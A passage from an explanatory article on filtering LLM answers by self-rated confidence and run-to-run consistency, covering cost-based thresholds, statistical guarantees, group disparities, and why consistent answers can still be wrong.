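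The curves also show more coverage levels than the score can separate. The score has only four possible values, so an operator has at most three useful thresholds, and a cut at exactly 30% or 50% coverage usually splits a group of tied answers. Any gain from splitting that group comes from the order of the items. Gemma 3 1B, a small model, had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, yet its accuracy rose by 12.6 points at 50% coverage. Cacioli attributes the rise to the model's low starting accuracy, but the accuracy of a random half of its answers would typically differ from that of the full set by only about two points. The order of tied items is a likelier cause, and it may also have affected Sonnet's figure at 30% coverage.

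### Seven signals on one hundred questions

Accuracy gains look much larger for a weak model. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (August 2026), Kaliaperumal had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model answered each problem once at temperature zero and four more times with sampling. The majority answer among the four samples was right on 62 problems.

A logistic regression then estimated the chance that each majority answer was right from seven easily computed signals: the majority's share of the votes, the entropy of the answers, the number of distinct answers, whether the majority matched the temperature-zero answer, whether it matched a separate verifier's choice, and the mean and spread of reply length. The signals did not include self-rated confidence. Kaliaperumal fitted the regression on four fifths of the problems at a time and scored the remaining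 fifth, which gave an AUROC of 0.83.

| Rank by estimated chance of being right | Right answers | Accuracy in this band | Accuracy of all answers down to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 47 of 50 | 94% | 94.0% |
| 51–75 | 6 of 25 | 24% | 70.7% |
| 76–100 | 9 of 25 | 36% | 62.0% |

Keeping the top half removes 35 errors and only 15 right answers, a far better ratio than Sonnet's. The middle column shows more clearly than the cumulative one that the regression separated the top half from the rest but did not separate the third quarter from the fourth. The last 25 answers were, if anything, more accurate than the 25 above them, so an operator would have little reason to set a threshold at 75% coverage.

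The 94% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 answers. With three errors, we can say with 95% confidence only that accuracy is at least 85%. Kaliaperumal also designed the analysis after seeing which answers were right, though before scoring it, and calls the result exploratory. The analysis compared the seven signals with a constant forecast of 62%, so we don't know whether they do better than the share of runs that gave the most common answer.

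### Comparing methods fairly

A method that answers fewer questions often looks more accurate for that reason alone. In an extreme case from PopQA, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026, *I-CALM*) invited Llama-3-8B to say "I don't know". Its error rate fell from 68% to 12%, but it answered only 0.2% of the questions.

One remedy is to compare tools' accuracy when each answers the same share of cases. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) did this for tools that infer voters' race or ethnicity from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 50.5% of the voters. When the conventional tool pyethnicity labelled only the 50.5% it was most confident about, it was right 94.1% of the time, 4.8 percentage points more often than Haiku, so much of Haiku's apparent accuracy came from declining hard cases.

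Comparing scores at equal coverage can also change whether a combined score looks better. *RA-DPO* (2026), a study of sexism detection, compared a learned combination of reliability signals with confidence alone in this way. The combination did better on GPT-4o, while confidence alone did better on the open models. The regression weights were fitted to predict correctness across all items, not to find the most accurate 80%.

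The other remedy is to compare coverage, the share of questions answered, at a fixed accuracy. In Cacioli's data, Sonnet 4.6 reached about 97% accuracy with 80% of its answers, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had to withhold half of theirs to reach that level. This comparison suits an operator who must meet a required accuracy and wants to answer as many questions as possible.

Measuring the accuracy gained requires grading the withheld answers too. Zong and colleagues could do this because they asked for a best guess whenever a model declined to answer. A threshold on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence that left 56% of questions answered withheld 66% of the wrong answers and kept 82% of the right ones, but 32% of the kept answers were still wrong.

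### When an answer is worth keeping

The best threshold depends on what wrong and withheld answers cost, so it can't be chosen from accuracy and coverage alone. Suppose a wrong answer costs a help desk $50 to fix, a withheld answer costs $5 because a person has to answer the question, and a right answer costs nothing. If p is the probability that the answer is right, giving it costs 50(1 − p) dollars on average, which is less than $5 when p is above 0.90. If the person's time costs $20 instead, the threshold falls to 0.60.

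The table applies both prices to the 1,000 invented questions with independent signals from the third section.

| Rule | Answers kept | Wrong among them | Accuracy | Total cost, $5 to withhold | Total cost, $20 to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 300 | 70.0% | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| High confidence | 710 | 150 | 78.9% | $8,950 | $13,300 |
| High consistency | 615 | 90 | 85.4% | $6,425 | $12,200 |
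| Both high | 465 | 45 | 90.3% | $4,925 | $12,950 |
| Keep nothing | 0 | 0 | – | $5,000 | $20,000 |

If handing a question to a person costs $5, the joint filter is the cheapest option, but it saves only $75 compared with handing over every question. At $20, filtering by consistency alone costs less than the joint filter, although the joint filter is more accurate. The two filters differ on the 150 answers that are consistent but not confident. These are right 70% of the time, so giving one costs $15 on average, which is more than a person costs at $5 but less than a person costs at $20.

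In general, if a right answer is worth a, a wrong one costs b and withholding is worth g, the expected value of answering is pa − (1 − p)b. It exceeds g when

p > (b + g)/(a + b)

This rule extends Chow's rule from the first section to cases in which right answers have their own value. In the help-desk example, a is 0, b is 50 and g is −5, so the threshold is 45/50. Like Chow's rule, it needs actual probabilities, so an operator must calibrate the model's self-ratings first.

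Models that are told the payoffs for answering and abstaining apply them poorly when choosing whether to answer. Zong and colleagues set a reward of 1 for a right answer, a penalty of 1 for a wrong one and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%. Raising the penalty to 100 moved this break-even point to 99.4%, but the error rate among the answers GPT-5 mini gave barely changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. With a reward of 40 for abstaining, abstaining always scored higher than even a right answer, but the model still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right.

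*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) also compared models' decisions to answer or abstain with their stated confidence. Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 seemed to follow the announced thresholds only because they almost always answered and their confidence ratings were almost always above the thresholds. It is safer for the program to estimate p from marked answers and apply the threshold itself.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

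A threshold that gave 95% accuracy on graded questions may do worse on new ones, especially if the operator chose it because it did well. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested simply picking the loosest threshold whose error rate on held-out questions met a target. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, thresholds on entropy-based scores missed strict targets by a wide margin on new questions. Adding a probe of the model's internal activations brought the error rates closer to the targets.

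A guarantee needs an upper bound on the error rate, like the one for the ten-answer example in the first section. If the operator fixes the threshold in advance and the filter keeps m answers with k errors, the exact binomial bound b solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m answers. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. With δ = 0.05, any error rate above b would produce k or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

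With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ, so m = ln δ / ln(1 − b). A claim of 95% accuracy at 95% confidence therefore takes 59 kept answers without an error, and a claim of 99% takes 299. Each error raises the requirement:

| Errors among kept answers | Kept answers needed to claim 90% accuracy | To claim 95% | To claim 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
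| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

These figures count only kept answers, so at 30% coverage, 59 require about 197 marked questions and 299 require about 1,000. Planning for only the minimum is also unwise, because even if a filter's kept answers have a true accuracy of 97%, there is only a 17% chance that 59 of them will contain no errors.

Most operators want to search for a threshold, but each one they try is another chance for a threshold that is too loose to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of tries with a binary search. Each step computes the bound on the error rate at a middle threshold. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to a looser threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one. With m marked examples, the search takes about log₂ m steps, or 13 for about 5,000 examples. They divide the allowed failure probability δ equally among the steps.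 On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they set a target of 1% error with δ = 0.001, and the filter kept 79% of new images with an error rate of 0.92%.

A joint filter has two thresholds to search over instead of one, and its error rate may rise as well as fall as either threshold tightens. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles both problems by testing, for each pair of thresholds, the hypothesis that the pair's true error rate is above the target. The method computes a p-value for each pair from marked data and certifies the pair if the hypothesis is rejected. The operator can then pick any certified pair, such as the one with the highest coverage, without weakening the guarantee.

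The p-values need a correction for the number of pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by that number. With 20 pairs, claiming 95% accuracy takes 117 kept answers without an error instead of 59, and claiming 99% takes 597. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this increase. The operator orders the pairs before seeing the data, usually from strict to loose, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure.

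Suppose an operator has 600 marked questions, nine pairs of thresholds and a target of at most 10% errors (the counts are invented). The first three pairs in the sequence give:

| Consistency at least | Confidence at least | Kept | Wrong | Observed error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95 | 150 | 4 | 2.7% | 0.0005 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 220 | 12 | 5.5% | 0.012 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 0.14 |

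Each p-value is the chance of seeing that few errors if the true rate were 10%. Fixed-sequence testing certifies the first two pairs and stops at the third, so coverage is 37%. The third pair's observed error rate is below the target, but not by enough to rule out a true rate of 10%. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0056 and certifies at most the first of these three pairs. A badly chosen order can stop fixed-sequence testing too early. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning the order from a separate part of the data.

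A simpler method is to choose the pair on one half of the marked questions and compute the exact bound on the other half. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves that this needs no correction for the search, because only one rule is tested on the second half. Splitting the questions leaves fewer answers for each step.

Zong and colleagues set a threshold for GPT-5 mini's stated confidence using one fifth of 14,267 PopQA questions. They used exact bounds on the error rate, corrected for testing 101 candidate thresholds. Across three prompts, a target of at most 30% errors kept 43–44% of the answers to the remaining questions, and 24–25% of the kept answers were wrong. A 20% target kept 16–25% of the answers, and a 10% target kept none.

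Fixed-sequence testing from ten starting points raised coverage at the 20% target from 19.7% to 23.2% for one prompt but certified no threshold for another.

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the marked ones. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a threshold can transfer between tests. On two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions, Jev gave about 47% of its answers a probability of at least 0.90. Of those answers, 1.8% were wrong on one test and 34.9% on the other. A new model version or a reworded confidence request also requires new marked questions.

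### The best of many subgroups

An operator who picks the topic, question type or threshold pair with the highest measured accuracy will overestimate its accuracy on new questions, because the high score is partly luck.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every topic, and someone marks 30 answers on each of 20 topics. There is a 93% chance that at least one topic will score 90% or more. That high score is due to chance, so the model's next 30 answers on the topic will still be right 80% of the time on average.

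The 59-answer rule fails in the same way. A set with a true accuracy of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of producing 59 answers without an error, but among 20 such sets, the chance that at least one produces 59 error-free answers is 63%. Zong and colleagues similarly warn that confidence intervals drawn separately at each threshold of a risk-coverage curve are no longer valid once someone has scanned the curve for the best point.

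When a group of answers is small, finding no errors in it is weak evidence that the error rate is low. In *Jev-ToM*, one of the nine tests had no errors among the 33 answers above the threshold. Taken alone, that result means the error rate could still be as high as 8.7%, and the bound is higher if we account for the group being picked out of nine. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the unanimous answers on AIME-2024 were all correct, but they covered only 10 of the 30 competition problems, so the upper bound on their error rate is 26%.

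An operator can avoid the bias by naming the subgroup before marking any answers, dividing δ by the number of subgroups examined, or marking a new sample of answers from the best-scoring subgroup. The last option is the easiest to get right.

### Which questions and people the filter leaves out

Filters tend to discard answers to harder questions, which may be the ones users most needed help with. In the four-model test, requiring unanimity kept 94% of the answers to GSM8K's school problems but only 53% of those to OlympiadBench's much harder ones. In an equal mix of the two, hard problems would make up half of the questions but only 36% of the kept answers. Overall accuracy would rise from 85% to 96%, and a reader who saw only the kept answers would overestimate how well the system handles hard problems.

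The gain in accuracy can also differ between groups of people or kinds of text. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested image and text classifiers on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They defined groups by combining the right label with a misleading cue, such as negation words in a test of whether one sentence implies another. On that test, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a test of hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose, though average accuracy improved.

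They explain this with the margin, which equals an answer's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in two groups of answers follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 1 in the first group and −0.25 in the second. When every question is answered, accuracy is 84% in the first group and 40% in the second. Removing answers with margins between −1 and 1 keeps 52% of the first group and raises its accuracy to 96%, but it keeps 33% of the second and lowers its accuracy to 32%. Confident answers in the second group are mostly wrong, so a stricter threshold increases the share of errors among the answers that remain.

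Jones and colleagues compared the real filters with a benchmark that spread the same numbers of right and wrong kept answers across groups at random. The worst group fared worse under the real filters than under the benchmark. Training the classifiers to be similarly accurate in every group largely solved the problem, but it required group labels. These were older classifiers whose confidence came from output probabilities, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to self-ratings or repeated runs, although the mechanism could apply to any score.

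*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) applied a fixed confidence threshold to the same questions in 51 languages and found that the share of answers kept varied by language. Translating the inputs reduced the differences.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that an overall guarantee doesn't prevent any of this. Suppose a filter keeps 900 answers for a majority group, 2% of them wrong, and 100 for a minority group, 25% of them wrong. The overall error rate is 4.3%, which meets a 5% target. A separate threshold for each group would lower the minority group's error rate but leave those users with even fewer answers. Each group would also need its own marked sample, with at least 59 kept answers to support a claim of 95% accuracy.

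### What the repeated runs cost

Measuring consistency requires several runs on every question, including those whose answers the system withholds. With five runs each, the 1,000 questions in the cost example take 5,000 runs, and the joint filter keeps 465 answers. That is almost 11 runs per kept answer, compared with 1.4 for a filter that uses a single self-rating.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the best cheaper alternative. At $20 per withheld question, consistency saves $1,100 compared with confidence alone but needs 4,000 more runs, so it pays if a run costs less than about 28 cents. At $5, the cheapest alternative is to hand every question to a person, which needs no runs. The joint filter saves only $75 compared with that, so a run must cost less than 1.5 cents.

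Whether a system falls above or below those limits depends on the length of its replies. Kaliaperumal lists a price of $6 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model. At that price, a reply of 2,000 tokens costs 1.2 cents, and a reply of 60,000 tokens, the cap in the Tartu study, costs 36 cents.

A program can skip some of the runs without changing the filter's decisions. If the filter takes its confidence from the first run, the program can stop after that run when the answer fails the confidence threshold. In the example, this would happen for 29% of the questions, lowering the average from 5 runs per question to 3.8. If the filter requires unanimity, the program can also stop as soon as two answers differ.

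## When are confident and consistent answers wrong?

A model can give a wrong answer consistently and with high confidence when the same cause, such as a common misconception, produces both the consistency and the confidence. For example, a model asked when the first transatlantic telegraph cable was completed might answer 1866 in every run, with a stated confidence of 95 each time. The first cable was completed in 1858 but failed within weeks, and the model may have read more about the first lasting cable, which dates from 1866. More runs would make the wrong answer seem more reliable.

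### The July 2026 audit

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, by Kaihua Ding, is the largest test of how often consistent answers are wrong. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The students asked a model each question 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and from AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

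Each student compared two conditions on the same questions: the small nano model against the mid-sized mini, mini with and without a prompt to reason step by step, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. Across the 12 combinations of condition and question set, the rank correlation between consistency and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. Runs are less likely to agree by chance on AIME because its questions have many possible answers.

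The table shows how an 80% consistency threshold would perform on GPQA. The row for mini without step-by-step reasoning comes from the comparison with the full GPT-4.1.

| Model | Accuracy of all majority answers | Share with at least 80% agreement | Accuracy of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
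| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA entries, but 48% of those were wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%). Keeping only the entries that reached 80% agreement would therefore raise its accuracy by four points, compared with 14 for mini with step-by-step reasoning. About 70% of GPT-4.1's errors would remain.

Many of these errors recurred when different students asked the same question with different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who asked the question, and on 50% it was consistently wrong for at least one. "Every student" means only a few people, because an average of 2.5 students covered each question in each condition. Ding also warns that a few GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, so some of the apparent errors may be correct.

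The data have other weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent (0.89 compared with 0.82), and both models got 48% right. The difference between the models in how well consistency predicted correctness was too small to distinguish from chance. The audit includes no OpenAI reasoning models, so its error rates may not apply to them.

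In a smaller check on three Claude models, Ding ran each of 48 GPQA questions ten times, without control over the temperature. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement across runs on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its highly consistent answers, and its correlation between consistency and correctness was 0.74, far higher than for any GPT-4.1 model. Ding emphasizes that the most consistent model was again not the most accurate, but the gap between Opus's 58% accuracy and Sonnet's 63% is only about two questions.

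### Fifty questions with both signals

The 48% error rate covers all consistent answers, whatever their stated confidence. Ding directly compared stated confidence with consistency only in a small test, in which GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 GPQA questions. Stated confidence was the average of ten ratings from 0 to 100.

| Signal | Questions with a usable score | Rank correlation with correctness (95% interval) | AURC (lower is better) |
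|---|---|---|---|
| Answer consistency | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.44 |
| Self-rated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.30 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.41 |
| Average of ranks | 50 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.55) | 0.37 |

Confidence seems to have the best AURC, at 0.30, but this figure isn't comparable with the others because the program could read a rating for only 39 questions, which Ding calls a favourable subset.

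Averaging the ranks gave nearly the same correlation as consistency alone but a lower AURC. This is only weak evidence that averaging helps, because there were just 50 questions and the intervals were so wide. On AIME, the program could read ratings for only three of the 50 questions, so the test provides almost no evidence about confidence there.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called a model's error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers and the answer at temperature zero were all wrong and had the same meaning. On trivia and science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A consistency check therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors.

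Semantic entropy, one of several scores tested on four models, separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54. These low figures almost follow from the definition of a self-consistent error, since no right answer can be more consistent than an error the model makes every time.

Other scores also did worse on the errors that consistency misses, though the definition of these errors doesn't require that. The AUROC of P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75. That is still better than chance, which is some reason to keep a confidence signal in the filter, but P(True) uses token probabilities and may do better than a stated rating.

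Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data may cause such errors, but they did not test this.

### A preference for one option

On multiple-choice questions, a model may also repeat an answer because of its position among the options. Ding gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions in the original order and in two random orders, with 50 runs for each. A model that chooses an answer for its content should choose the same content in all three orders. GPT-4.1 did so on 56% of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Both models also chose the last option, D, about 15% of the time whatever its content, compared with the 25% expected if they chose all four options equally often.

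Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A bias against choosing D can't easily explain this, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order. Chance may have contributed, since the confidence intervals overlap.

A larger comparison suggests that strong letter preferences aren't universal. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain letters, which stayed with those letters when Ali rotated the answer options. But this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it.

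### Training that concentrates answers

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. This post-training can make the model give its most common answer in more of its runs without changing which answer that is.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 90% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer to another 60% of the time. With many runs, a consistency threshold of 0.8 keeps the right answer and withholds the wrong one. Now suppose each question has two possible answers, and training in effect raises each answer's probability to the fourth power and rescales them to sum to 1. The right answer's share rises to almost 100% and the wrong answer's to 84%, so the threshold keeps both. The chance that five runs on the second question all give the wrong answer rises from 8% to 41%.

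Ding suggests this may explain GPT-4.1's high consistency but did not test it. Evidence from other models is mixed. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), training a Qwen3 4B model on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, lowered the AUROC of its confidence on four of five question sets. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared three kinds of post-training. After reinforcement learning, right solutions mostly had higher confidence than wrong ones. After a form of distillation, in which a model learns from another model, wrong solutions could have higher confidence than right ones.

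Higher consistency after training doesn't prove that a model is overconfident, because training can also improve consistency and accuracy together. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models learned from the majority answers in debates between copies of themselves, and gains in consistency correlated with gains in accuracy at more than 0.86. The method in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) raised the average share of the most common answer from 0.68 to 0.81 on competition mathematics problems. The most common answer was also correct more often, so training did more than make the model repeat the answers that were already most common.

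### Confidence that reflects commitment

Stated confidence may partly measure how likely a model is to keep its answer. Kumaran (June 2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on four ordinary and four reasoning models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence before being told about a second step. In that step, it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

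Kumaran calculated how well the rating predicted the later choice and how well it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. The gap was about the same for ordinary and reasoning models. Token probabilities showed no such gap on average.

Confidence could predict whether a model gives an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if confidence measured only the evidence for the answer. If a model gives every answer whose confidence exceeds some threshold, its confidence will predict that choice almost perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the confidence ratings that token probabilities could account for. If the ratings were only a noisy measure of the same evidence, the remainder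 should predict neither the choice nor correctness. For the ordinary models, it still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49.

This argument depends on token probabilities capturing nearly all of a model's evidence about correctness. That is plausible for the ordinary models, whose token probabilities predicted correctness better than their ratings did, but doubtful for reasoning models, whose ratings were the better predictor in four of the seven combinations that allowed a comparison. Ratings can still be useful despite the average gap, since their AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77.

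Kumaran found the same gap in Gemma 4 31B, where a probe of the model's activations just after it answered predicted its later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 but the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Adding an activation pattern linked to low stated confidence, but not to low token probability, made the model say "I don't know" more often, so the link between confidence and commitment is at least partly causal.

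Kumaran compared confidence with token probabilities, not with repeated runs. If a model is also more committed to answers it would repeat, high confidence and high consistency will tend to occur together on wrong answers. That kind of overlap can make filtering by both worse than filtering by consistency alone. Nobody seems to have directly tested the link between commitment and repetition.

### Related questions and fragile answers

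Even when a model gives the same correct answer in every run, misleading material in the prompt can easily change that answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 runs. When they added misleading material, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

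They proposed looking for fragile answers by asking related questions. For the telegraph cable, these might cover who led the project, which ships laid the cable and why it failed. The score, which they call neighbour-consistency belief, is

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is the share of runs that answer the original question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. Suppose the model always gets the telegraph question right but answers four related questions correctly in 100%, 90%, 50% and 20% of runs. The product of those four shares is 0.09 and its fourth root is 0.55, so the score is 0.55, although the consistency of the original answer is 1. A single related question that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

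Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each. Among the facts that a model answered with perfect consistency, they compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The table shows how much accuracy fell when simulated peers tried to mislead the model.

| Model | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
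| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Asking related questions therefore provides information that consistency on the original question doesn't. The drops are much smaller than in the test on 995 questions, so the 33.8% from that test is a poor guide to how fragile such answers usually are. Asking the model to reconsider its answer reduced the drop for the low-scoring Qwen3 facts from 28.8% to 16.0%, but reasoning step by step before answering sometimes made the drop larger.

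An operator can't use the score directly as a filter, because calculating it requires the right answers to the original question and all the related ones. The experiment also started with right answers, so it measured which of those the model still gives when shown misleading material, not which consistent answers are wrong. A version for new questions could check whether the replies to related questions contradict one another, but it would need its own test. A model with a coherent misconception about the 1866 cable might pass that check.

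### Rephrased questions and shuffled options

If a model's answer depends on an incidental detail of wording or layout, changing that detail between runs should reveal the dependence. An operator who already runs a multiple-choice question five times can do this without extra runs by shuffling the options each time, translating the chosen letters back into the options' text, and measuring consistency on the text. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1's majority answer changed with the order of the options on 44% of the questions, so shuffling would have made the runs disagree on many questions where they had agreed in one order.

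Shuffling the answer options can't reveal a misconception, because the model will pick the same wrong option wherever it appears. A separate test is also needed to show whether answers that stay the same after shuffling are right more often, since a model may change a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

Rephrasing also works for free-text questions, where it can catch some confident errors. Khan and Fu give examples of confident wrong answers that changed when the question was reworded. But rephrasing may add little to repeating the same question. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compared the two on GPT-4.1 models and found that scores based on paraphrased questions performed much like those based on repetition. A method that checked whether the answer stayed the same across different contexts usually did better than both. All these checks still rely on one model, which may give the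 same wrong answer however the question is worded.

### Disagreement with other models

Other models can expose such a belief if they don't share it. In April 2026, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, described a method, developed largely at MIT, that compares a model's answers with those of similar models. It uses three quantities:

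- own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the comparison models' answers
- cross-model term = total uncertainty − own disagreement

Suppose a model wrongly answers 1866 to the telegraph question in every run, so its disagreement with itself is 0. Of four other models, three always answer 1858 and one always answers 1866. With exact matching, the cross-model term is 0.75, and so is total uncertainty. A consistency filter would keep the wrong answer, but a threshold on total uncertainty could reject it.

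Hamidieh and colleagues describe total uncertainty as the sum of the disagreement among a model's own answers and a cross-model term. But the model's disagreement with itself cancels out of that sum, so the final score depends only on how far its answers differ from those of the comparison group.

One study tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To keep computation equal, it compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. Among the 5% of cases where a model's repeated answers disagreed least, disagreement between models was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it helped identify errors that consistency missed. For Mistral-7B, total uncertainty, which combines both kinds of disagreement, had an average AUROC of 0.72. The other methods, including one that combined consistency and stated confidence, reached at most 0.64.

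The gain in selective accuracy was smaller. When the system kept 80% of the answers, choosing them by total uncertainty made them on average about 0.7 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by the model's disagreement with itself. Total uncertainty did 3.0 points better on HotpotQA but 2.0 points worse on TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions that several models might well share.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing a model's answers with those of a group of other models works best when right answers are similar and wrong answers differ, as in factual questions and translation. It works less well on open-ended tasks such as summarization, where good answers can also differ. In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that using models from different companies for the group worked better than more complex ways of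 choosing them.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistake. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions:

| Claude model | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Each model also gave the shared wrong answers very consistently, so requiring both agreement between models and consistency would not have removed most of them. GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer as each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions (22 to 29). With ten shared errors, at least a third of the answers on which GPT-4.1 agreed with Haiku or Sonnet were wrong. Sonnet alone was wrong on 37% of its GPQA questions, so requiring agreement with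 GPT-4.1 may have done little to improve accuracy. Errors in the answer key could explain some of the shared errors, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing a mistake if the key was wrong.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on free-text questions. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The comparable figure for GPT-4.1 and Sonnet is roughly 40%, assuming GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, though Ding did not require perfect consistency. The format probably explains much of the difference. A multiple-choice question offers only three wrong answers, all written to be tempting, while free text allows many mistakes. GPQA is also much harder than the trivia and science questions that Tan and colleagues used.

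Larger comparisons confirm that models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate, so the problem may grow as models improve. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten question sets and measured how often pairs gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. They also measured how similar the models' writing was on unrelated prompts, using how well a compression program could use patterns in one model's text to shorten another's. The corrected rate of shared errors was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar, about half as high but still above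 chance.

An operator could use such a measure to choose a comparison model without marked answers or access to the model's internals. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a group of them more accurate.
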